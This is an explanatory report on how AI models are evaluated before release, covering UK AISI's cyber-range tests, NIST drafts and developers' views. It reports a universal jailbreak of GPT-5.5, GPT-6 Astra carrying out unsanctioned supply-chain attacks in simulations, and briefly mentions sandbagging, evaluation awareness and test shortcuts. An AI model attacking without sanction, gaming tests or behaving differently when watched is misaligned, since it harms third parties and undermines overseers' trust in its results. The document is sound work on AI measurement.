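# Standards for evaluating AI models and for testing them before release

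## What an evaluation is and who takes part

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks that a tester gives the model under stated conditions to measure what it can do, how it tends to behave or how well its protections work. Developers evaluate their models while they build them and again before release. Governments, companies and non-profit groups also run evaluations, sometimes before the public can use the model. The results affect whether a developer releases a model, what protections it adds and what warnings governments give. There is no agreed standard for designing, running or reporting these tests, and no agreement on who should run them or how much access testers need.

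Most of the models covered here are large language models, the kind behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply. When connected to other software, they can also run programs, search the web and work on a task for hours. Nobody can list in advance everything a new model will be able to do, so testers have to find out by trying it on different tasks.

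### One test from start to finish

An evaluation can test, for example, whether a model can break into a company's computer network. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just announced. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is AISI's short public account of the test.

A test has to start with a narrower question than "is this model good at hacking?" *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies), recommends that evaluators first decide why they are testing and then exactly what they want to measure. UK AISI already had capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73%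 of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines, so it was still unknown whether a model could carry out the whole chain.

The tester then chooses the tasks. UK AISI used a cyber range called "The Last Ones". AISI describes a cyber range as an expert-built simulation of a network, with its machines, services and weaknesses arranged into a sequence of attacks. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. A range has construct validity if it measures the ability the tester has in mind, but it can fail to do so in unexpected ways. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got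 stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure gave little information about its skill with industrial systems.

A language model alone only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around it. In a test like this one, the harness passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps track of earlier steps. The harness can determine the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.5 model did better on cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available during long runs. Evaluators use the term elicitation for adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. They must also choose whether to leave on the model's safeguards, which are its training to refuse harmful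 requests and the filters and monitors around it.

Evaluators then need to run the test more than once, because a model's output can vary between attempts. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). The International Network advises starting with small trial runs to catch faults, and keeping complete logs of every run.

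Testers can score a model by counting how many of the range's 32 steps it completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was also the first model to go all the way to takeover, which it did in three of its ten attempts. Someone tracking progress will care more about the average, while a defender facing an attacker who can try again should care more about the three takeovers. Testers also need to read the logs before they trust either number, because a model can score well by taking a shortcut, such as finding a solution file left in the test environment.

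The report should let a reader judge how broadly the result applies. UK AISI stated that its range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. It therefore limited its claim to small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already has access. These limits concern external validity, which is whether a result under test conditions holds in real use. Performance was also still rising at the token limit, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

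The last step is for someone to make a decision based on the results. UK AISI advised organisations to cover basics such as security updates, access controls and logging, and it decided to build harder ranges because undefended ones would soon be unable to distinguish between the best models. By December it had results from one harder range, Zero Energy, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates a better-protected company network with no deliberately planted route in. With safeguards off, the two OpenAI models in the title compromised it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.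 Zorz also lists the caveats: no security staff were watching the network, and a router fault let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the fault, if it was there throughout, did not make the task easy.

Developers also base decisions on such evidence. OpenAI's internal rules set a "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. When Astra's early test results were too strong to rule that level out, OpenAI stepped up the testing of its safeguards and security controls. Even a good test may go unused, though. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the US government's testing centre appears to have tested Mythos days before the administration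 restricted it, and concludes that the findings had little influence on the decision.

### Four kinds of test

The network attack was a capability test. It measured what the model can do when someone tells it to try. The same network could be used for three other kinds of test, and it is easy to mistake the result of one kind for the result of another.

A safeguard test leaves the protections on and measures how hard an attacker must work to get past them. UK AISI ran such a test on GPT-5.5 and, according to OpenAI, found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A model can have both a high capability score and strong safeguards, so the Zero Energy result does not describe the version of the model that the public uses.

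A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Here the tester would give the model an ordinary job on the network and see whether it broke into other machines while doing it. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Propensity is harder to test than capability because a model that recognises it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) may behave differently.

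An uplift study would compare human attackers who have the model with human attackers who have only, say, an internet search, and measure how much better the first group does. UK AISI did not measure this for Zero Energy. Researchers increasingly run uplift studies as randomised controlled trials, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts rules from economics, psychology and clinical research for these trials. In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its own draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

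A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of test items with a scoring rule. Many capability tests are benchmarks, but a single red-team exercise, in which experts attack a model's safeguards by whatever means they can think of, is an evaluation but not a benchmark.

### The institutes and the other testers

The government institutes date from November 2023, when Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced one of its own. Days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that required NIST to produce guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, and guidelines for red-teaming. During 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, drafted advice for developers on managing the risk of people misusing their models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes,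 and that November the US Commerce and State Departments hosted the founding meeting of the International Network in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Late that year the American and British institutes jointly tested a model before its release.

All three bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but is still better known as CAISI.

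CAISI leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Developers take part voluntarily, under agreements made with the centre since 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Transformer dates the halt in publishing model assessments to June 2026. NIST's website does include an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month, so the halt was either partial or not immediate.

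UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, by Transformer's count. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems (the most advanced models of their time) within about two years of its founding. It has no regulatory powers either, but it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design of Zero Energy.

Developers remain the largest party in practice. They run most of the tests, decide who else can test a model before release, and usually make the release decision. A small group of private evaluators also takes part. METR, a non-profit, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system becomes unlikely to finish it. Apollo Research looks for deception, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Irregular, a security company, tests attack skills, partly on real software and hardware. Irregular's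 *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at full attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI saw the same jump between those models using different tasks, and the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

Academics mostly work on method. When NIST asked for comments on a draft guide, researchers at Princeton University sent it their findings on the reliability of AI agents. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the think tank RAND and six universities, addresses the practical problems of uplift studies.

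### Guides, standards and legal requirements

People often call any document about good testing a "standard", but these documents differ greatly in how binding they are. A best-practice guide, such as NIST's draft AI 800-2, is advice that nobody has to follow. NIST introduced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. It is written for technical staff and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network's guide builds on the draft and is also voluntary.

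A voluntary consensus standard is a text that interested parties agree on through a formal procedure run by a standards body such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Adoption is optional, but companies can write the standard into contracts and auditors can check against it. NIST has tried to speed up the procedure with "zero drafts", early texts for standards bodies to work from. One of them is an overarching framework for AI testing that NIST wants to fit with existing and future ISO standards.

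The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Its Code of Practice, which developers may sign as a way to show they comply, requires those evaluations to be reproducible and valid both inside and outside the test setting. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and no law requires a developer to act on the findings of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

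### Four views of a shared standard

One view is that public measurement bodies such as NIST and the International Network should write the standard, with the same terms for every developer. OpenAI argues for a more flexible approach, in which evaluators fit each test to the claim it has to support and developers help them get the model's best performance. Others think that testing the model is too narrow and want independent auditors to examine the whole company. A draft bill in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, would partly do this by requiring frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, but it would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. A fourth view is that security agencies should test models confidentially, because they know the most about weapons and cyberattacks and because a detailed public report could help an attacker.

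These views can overlap, and a country could adopt parts of several. They differ on several practical questions. Should every model face the same setup, or should testers look for each model's best performance? How many test items and runs does it take to support a claim, and when does a score measure what it appears to measure? How much access should outsiders have before release, and how much of what they find should they publish? How can they keep a dangerous test away from real systems? Should the law require any of this, and if so, what should happen when a model does badly?

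## The view that public measurement bodies should write the standard

Two laboratories can give the same model the same questions and report different scores, because they worded the prompts differently, allowed different numbers of attempts or marked the answers with different software. People who want public bodies to write the testing standard argue that a score means little until someone else can reproduce it, which requires shared terms and methods. They think a public measurement body is better placed to settle these than developers, who have models to sell.

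In the United States, the public measurement body is NIST, which already sells laboratories reference materials with precisely known properties so that they can check their instruments. NIST complains that some published benchmark results lack error bars and that many evaluations have no human score or other baseline. In its own testing programmes, everyone works on common tasks with the same data and metrics, which NIST argues lowers the cost of research and helps people see which approaches are promising. UK AISI applies similar reasoning across countries in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), arguing that results should become easier to compare if institutes with leading expertise agree on methods.

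The view also has supporters outside government. In March 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups wrote to NIST. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for AI and argues that NIST has the expertise and credibility to bring some coherence to the field.

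Even the vocabulary is not yet standardized. NIST uses "performance optimization" for what the International Network calls "capability elicitation". The Network also calls a single set of test items an "evaluation", but acknowledges that others call this a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. NIST and the Network work closely together, so the confusion is probably worse among testers who do not.

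### NIST's draft guide to benchmark tests

NIST's draft AI 800-2 is the most developed attempt at a common method. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. CAISI acknowledges that such tests cannot answer every question, but they are useful to organisations short of time, money or expertise.

The draft describes nine practices, grouped into three parts that follow the order of a test. Suppose a company wants to know which of two models is better at graduate-level science questions. It would first write down that purpose, look for a benchmark that fits it, and check whether either model might have seen the questions in training. Then it would design the procedure, write the code, run the test while recording the settings and results, and look for bugs. Finally, it would calculate the uncertainty in the scores (a companion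 document, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for this), share details of the test, and limit its claims to what the results support.

Only some of the draft's recommendations are settled practice. The draft labels the release of transcripts, for example, as an "emerging" practice, and NIST asked commenters which of its recommendations were already established. It was sensible to ask this before turning the draft into anything more formal, since a standard written before practice is settled may require things few testers know how to do.

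Comments closed on 31 March. CAISI did not plan to publish them, but some authors released their own.

The researchers at Princeton University wanted the guide to cover reliability as well as capability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, models became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. An average score can hide poor reliability. For example, two agents might each complete 70% of their tasks, but one always fails on the same 30% while the other fails on a different 30% each time. An owner can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second.

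The Princeton group divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with reworded instructions and software faults, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. The researchers ran each task five times and asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. They also wanted NIST to make the release of transcripts a precondition for meaningful safety evaluation. In a simulated customer service benchmark, they found from transcripts that the models broke the rules most often by making wrong charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores did not reveal.

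The NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models that recommend homes to buyers show racial bias or steer buyers by race. It concluded that the most consequential decisions come in the first part of the guide, when the tester decides what to measure, and that even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if that choice is wrong. Automated scoring also missed invented answers and faulty prompts, which the NFHA's staff caught by checking the raw data by hand.

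The coalition therefore asked NIST to include discrimination testing in the guide. Testers would check whether a model treats identical requests differently depending on a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic, and whether its outputs leave some groups worse off. The groups also asked for new benchmarks in areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice, stricter standards for systems in those areas, monitoring after deployment, and advice on what to do when testers find harm.

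NIST could adopt most of Princeton's requests without changing what kind of document AI 800-2 is. However, running each task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, which will matter to the small organisations the guide is supposed to help. The coalition's requests are harder to fit in because several would "require" something, which a voluntary guide cannot do. Deciding which harms deserve mandatory testing is also a political choice, and NIST's standing depends partly on avoiding such choices. But the coalition is right that a guide to running tests well does little to prevent people from testing the wrong thing.

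NIST appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026, eight months after comments closed.

### The International Network's guide

The International Network has based its own guide on NIST's draft. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the Network's members and people from industry in San Diego, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They agreed on eight points, which UK AISI lists in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, they agreed that evaluators should include estimates of uncertainty and explain their main findings in language that policymakers can follow. They did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, or how much testers should disclose about dangerous capabilities. NIST notes that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's work, including AI 800-2.

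Britain, which coordinates the Network in 2026, said it would lead the work of turning these points into detailed guidance. The Network completed its first guide in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators who run tests that others built, and it refers them to AI 800-2 for more detail at nearly every stage.

The guide also gives advice on elicitation and on practical problems such as automated marking. Testers who automate may drift towards testing abilities that software can easily score instead of the ability that matters, so the guide recommends making automation a deliberate choice and comparing the software's marks with human marks on a sample. The same model can also perform differently depending on which company's servers run it. To catch this, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores or other evaluations,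 and investigate large gaps. The developer's scores are a slightly awkward reference point for an independent tester, but often no other will be available.

The guide does not cover safeguard tests, propensity tests, uplift studies or assessments that need a specialist's judgement. It also excludes tests of agents, although much of its advice applies to them. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret results, and it has no counterpart to the third part of AI 800-2, on analysis and reporting, beyond some advice on uncertainty and record-keeping. The San Diego participants had agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, but the guide gives no instructions on that.

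These exclusions cover most of what made UK AISI's Zero Energy test informative: agents, a purpose-built network and a judgement about what the result means for real companies. A new evaluator could follow the Network's guide and still not know how to run such a test.

The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. For other kinds of tests, it refers readers to existing work, such as METR's protocol for testing agents and RAND's advice on uplift studies. It plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance. Some members have published papers on the open questions. The French institute's paper on limited resources recommends asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then starting with tests that need few resources to see whether more demanding ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute has written about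 testing whole AI systems, and Canada's about what evaluators should disclose.

### Custom assessments and hidden tests

Two other NIST projects show how differently people can understand "a common method". One helps each organisation design its own assessment, while the other gives every model the same hidden test.

The custom approach is called TEVV-Athlon, from "test, evaluation, verification and validation". NIST published the draft, AI 200-2, in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. An organisation starts with its own goals for an AI system and builds an assessment around them. It puts the system through what NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) calls "events", and uses "tools" to produce data on "blocks", which relate to the things it wants to measure. Corporate Compliance Insights gives the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and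 construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, contrasts the method with one-size-fits-all tests in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Because of this flexibility, a hospital and a bank could both follow TEVV-Athlon correctly and produce results that nobody can compare. The framework standardises how an organisation plans a test, but not the test itself. That is reasonable for a buyer checking whether a product suits its needs, but of little help to a government that wants to know which of two models is more dangerous.

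NIST launched the hidden-test project, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. It addresses contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the test questions and so scores higher than it would on new ones. In the road map, NIST (2026) describes two groups of participants. Data providers submit a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes a table that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty. Data providers learn how leading models handle their problem, and model providers learn how they compare with competitors.

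AITE is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests in four phases. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and use models that handle both images and text. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. None of the initial tests measures the dangerous capabilities that worry governments most.

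Hidden data also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. The Princeton group used a version of the customer service benchmark from which testers had removed known marking errors. Those errors had made some agents look overconfident when they were right. Outsiders can look for such errors in a public benchmark, but with AITE they have to trust NIST and the data provider to find them.

### When institutes test the same model

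Two laboratories can follow the same written method and get different results. Chemistry laboratories check for this by measuring samples of the same material and comparing their results. If competent laboratories disagree, the method probably leaves too much to the individual tester.

The International Network has tried something similar. For its founding meeting in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's freely available model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. The organisers warned afterwards that small differences in method, and in how testers optimise the model's performance, can affect the results. A 2025 exercise tested agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and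 Britain leading the work on cybersecurity.

These exercises are the best practical argument for having a public body organise comparisons. An institute working alone cannot easily tell whether its score reflects the model or its own staff's habits, and a company has little reason to organise a comparison that might embarrass it.

The American and British institutes also work together. NIST lists a preliminary joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Pooling staff and tools can improve an assessment, but a joint assessment checks the method only if each institute runs the tests separately and they compare results.

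Testers can sometimes reach the same conclusion without a shared method, as UK AISI and Irregular did about GPT-6 Astra's improved attack skills. When an improvement is that large, two different tests may be more convincing than the same test run twice, since both runs would share any flaw. A shared method matters more for measuring small differences and for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

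### From a draft to a formal standard

A testing method can become a formal standard in four steps: a draft, a pilot, a comparison between laboratories, and adoption by a standards body.

Government staff usually write the draft, but they need help from developers, who have the most experience running the newest models. CAISI drew on its work with leading American AI companies when it wrote AI 800-2. Academics and civil society groups then look for gaps, as Princeton and the NFHA did. NIST has also set up a consortium on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups assigned to different aspects of measurement and evaluation.

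In a pilot, testers find out what goes wrong when they use the method. NIST piloted ARIA, a programme it launched in May 2024 to study the risks and effects of AI systems, initially large language models. After the first pilot, ARIA 0.1, NIST planned to improve how its scoring system handles uncertainty, combines different kinds of data and weights its indicators. NIST will use AITE's first phase similarly, to refine how it works with outside partners.

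Developers supply the models for a pilot, and other companies and non-profits can supply the tests and software. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, through a partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software is meant to let testers meet the security needs of both the model's developer and the data's owner. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

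The comparison between laboratories needs several competent testers and a model they can all use. Government institutes can organise this, as the Network has done. A freely available model such as Llama makes it easier, because nobody has to negotiate access. For an unreleased model, the developer would have to give several institutes access at the same time.

After that, the text goes to a standards body. ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish joint standards that national delegations of experts negotiate and vote on. NIST asked for comments by September 2025 on an outline for its "zero draft" on AI testing. Under the outline, practitioners would define their objectives, derive requirements from them and then choose suitable methods. NIST acknowledges in the outline that some things are testable in theory but not feasible to test in practice.

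The European route has more legal weight. Two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally accepts such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. The Code of Practice fills this role less formally until a standard for general-purpose models exists.

These steps need not happen in strict order, but no one has yet taken a single method through all of them. AI 800-2 is a draft, AITE is a pilot, and the Network has run comparisons with methods it later revised.

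### Speed, scope and uptake

Critics can point to how long the documents take. NIST published its first draft of AI 800-1, on managing the misuse of powerful models, in July 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), a page last updated in January 2025, invites comments on a second draft until that March. AI 800-2 has now been a draft for ten months. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" just after NIST stopped taking comments on that draft, and by December newer models had also beaten Zero Energy. A guide that takes a year to finish may describe how people tested models that are two generations old.

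Defenders can reply that a draft is already useful. The Network built on AI 800-2 before it was final, and a company could do the same. Much of the content will also stay relevant as models change, because testers will still need to state their purpose, record their settings and report uncertainty. Advice on which benchmarks are hard enough or how to stop an agent from cheating goes out of date faster, but a standards body could keep it in a separate document and revise it more often. CAISI's small budget may also explain part of the delay.

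The narrow scope is a more serious weakness. Public bodies began with the tests that are easiest to standardise, while decisions about dangerous models depend heavily on tests of agents, safeguards and uplift. Supporters reply that coverage is growing. AI 800-2 already applies to some agent systems, and the Network plans to cover agents next. NIST is taking comments on its uplift draft until 22 February 2027, and its AI 800-4 covers monitoring after deployment, one of the subjects the civil rights coalition raised. This partly answers the criticism, but drafts on the hardest tests are arriving after developers have already had to make release decisions that depended on those tests.

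A government body may also not be fully neutral. In its account of the Network's work, NIST writes of wanting to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI has published several assessments of Chinese models, and China does not belong to the Network. Clear methods partly address this concern because they let a sceptic in another country repeat a test, but only if the model is freely available and the dataset is public.

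Finally, these documents are all voluntary. A developer can ignore AI 800-2, or follow only the easy parts and describe its tests as consistent with NIST guidance. Supporters expect other pressures to partly substitute for a legal requirement. Buyers can ask for evidence that meets a standard, and the US government is a large buyer. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluation when the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, procures models for USAi, a government AI platform. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice already commit to valid and reproducible tests, so they need some accepted way to show that theirs qualify.

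NIST could measure whether this changes how companies test. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for the agency, suggests starting with a "theory of change", an account of how a standard should lead to its intended effects, which researchers can then check against what happened. GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* explains that the report proposes this because AI standards often lack clear metrics of their own. For AI 800-2, a simple first check could be to compare how many of the reports developers published before and after January 2026 give error bars.

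## The view that tests should be fitted to each claim and agreed with developers

The companies that build the most advanced models also want shared standards, and several help write them. But they resist a standard that requires one fixed procedure for every model. They would rather fit each test to the claim it checks and have testers work out the details with the developer.

### Why developers resist a single procedure

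One reason is that it is hard to specify in advance what to test for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, made this argument in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Writing test requirements is fairly simple for a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, because it takes one kind of input, gives one kind of answer and has well-understood risks. It is harder for a general-purpose model, which doesn't have these limits. The Forum therefore asked NIST to put separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models in an appendix to its "zero draft" on testing.

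The Forum also wants testers to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond that of other tools people already have, including tools that don't use AI. This is reasonable for chemistry advice that is already in textbooks, but it also means that a model can look acceptable because its competitors are dangerous. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning. If similarly capable public models have few protections, Google considers the marginal risk of releasing its own likely to be low.

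Developers also argue that they know their models best, because they have watched them through training and know which tools and settings help the models most. Google's approach suggests that this knowledge is a better guide to some risks than to others. To judge whether a model can speed up AI research, Google may look at its own progress as well as test scores, because it does not expect others to put much more effort into such research. For other risks, it acknowledges that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous capability.

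Tests also go out of date quickly, as UK AISI found when new models beat its cyber ranges within months. And any fixed measure can miss something important. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the data but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could presumably differ a lot in what they can do. Pachocki had suggested using other measurements too.

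### Three purposes for outside tests

The Forum's report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) sets out what developers want from outsiders. It lists three purposes, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. They might rerun a test in which a model fell just below a dangerous threshold. They might review the method, for example to see whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a biological weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or they might go through the developer's whole argument, from test results to the decision to release, looking for weak steps. Each check can miss problems. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of the method will not catch bugs that appear only when the test runs, and that a review of documents shows how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ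 from how they work in practice.

METR's work with Anthropic shows that confirmation can be more than a formality. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Robustness means that outsiders test the developer's conclusions with different methods of their own choosing. They may use their own tasks, as METR and Apollo Research do, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. The Frontier Model Forum also lets a company's own staff do some of this work if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. That may be good practice, but it hardly counts as third-party assessment.

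Supplementation means bringing in outside expertise or staff to help with the developer's own assessment. A company might hire virologists, for example, to design a biology test that its own researchers could not write. Nobody checks that assessment. A company that announces "third-party testing" could mean any of the three, so readers need to know which.

The report describes member companies carrying out outside assessments "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the decision to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while models close to one might benefit from independent methods as well. This saves scarce experts for the models that matter most. But developers usually rely on their own tests to judge how close a model is to the threshold. A developer that used a weak harness could underestimate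 its model and therefore decide that it doesn't need the outside evaluators who would have noticed the error.

The Forum presents all this as a description of current practice and acknowledges that technical standards do not exist yet. It wants outside tests to complement internal ones, not replace them, and wants assessors to receive only the information they need. It also lists standardised methods and reporting as work still to do, so its members do not oppose standards in principle.

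### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is more specific about how to design a test. It starts from the idea that a score measures the model and its harness together, so a model may fail in one setup but not in another.

OpenAI therefore asks testers to state which of three kinds of claim they are making, and gives each its own setup and evidence.

| Claim | Setup | Evidence to report |
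|---|---|---|
| The model can do this kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have | Why this setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability, and what it cost |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
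| The safeguards hold against a certain attacker | The strongest attack that such an attacker could credibly make | Which safeguards were on, how the testers attacked them, and how much effort they could use |

The same simulated company network could be used for all three. To find out whether a model can take over the network, the tester should give it every reasonable advantage, and OpenAI regards a low score caused by an avoidably poor harness as a measurement failure. To compare two models, the tester should hold the conditions constant, even if neither model does its best. If each model gets its own optimised harness, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a comparison of systems, because the harness may explain part of the difference.

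OpenAI's example of a good comparison is METR's estimate of how long a task AI systems can handle. METR uses the same tasks and scoring for every model, with a small set of reusable harnesses. When it added tasks and changed the software that runs them, it retested models under the new setup. OpenAI accepts fixed procedures for such comparisons but objects to using the resulting score as a measure of the most a model can do.

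A test of a model's safeguards has to match the attackers they are meant to stop. When UK AISI found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, it used OpenAI's coding software, Codex, to build a harness that kept the attack pattern in place from one message to the next. A test that used only simple prompts would have supported a much narrower claim. But OpenAI warns that testers can also exaggerate a danger by giving the attacker an unrealistic budget. Someone therefore has to decide which attackers are realistic, and the company whose safeguards are being tested has an interest in that decision.

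Much of this is compatible with NIST's draft guide, which also tells testers to begin with their purpose. A public standard could let testers choose the harness but require them to name the kind of claim and justify the setup. It would still need rules for propensity tests, which the playbook leaves for later. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers some of what those rules would need to address. Anthropic uses "safety eval" for a test of whether a model does the right thing with a given input. These inputs include innocent requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about a drug dose.

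### Codex as a baseline

OpenAI also asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to use Codex as a "common floor". They may use other harnesses, but should run at least one baseline through Codex, because users are likely to rely on it too.

For OpenAI's own models, this request is mostly sensible. Testing with Codex makes evaluators less likely to underestimate a model because of a poor homemade harness. It also gives different laboratories a common reference point. If their Codex scores agree but their other scores do not, their own harnesses are a likely cause. The command-line version of Codex is open source, so testers can inspect it.

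The main risk is that evaluators will treat the minimum as enough. An evaluator with two weeks and a small budget may run only the Codex baseline, and the developer will then have chosen the whole setup. A coding tool may also be a poor harness for tasks that have little to do with code. OpenAI can change Codex, so scores from different months may not be comparable unless testers record the version. Evaluators can deal with most of these problems by also running at least one harness they choose themselves.

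OpenAI also suggests that the command-line version could serve as the shared harness for comparing coding agents, including those built on other companies' models. This is harder to defend because OpenAI's models have probably had more training with Codex than their competitors have, so a comparison that looks equal may favour them. A fixed set of harnesses from several companies, which the playbook also allows, would be fairer but would cost more to run.

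### Where other developers differ

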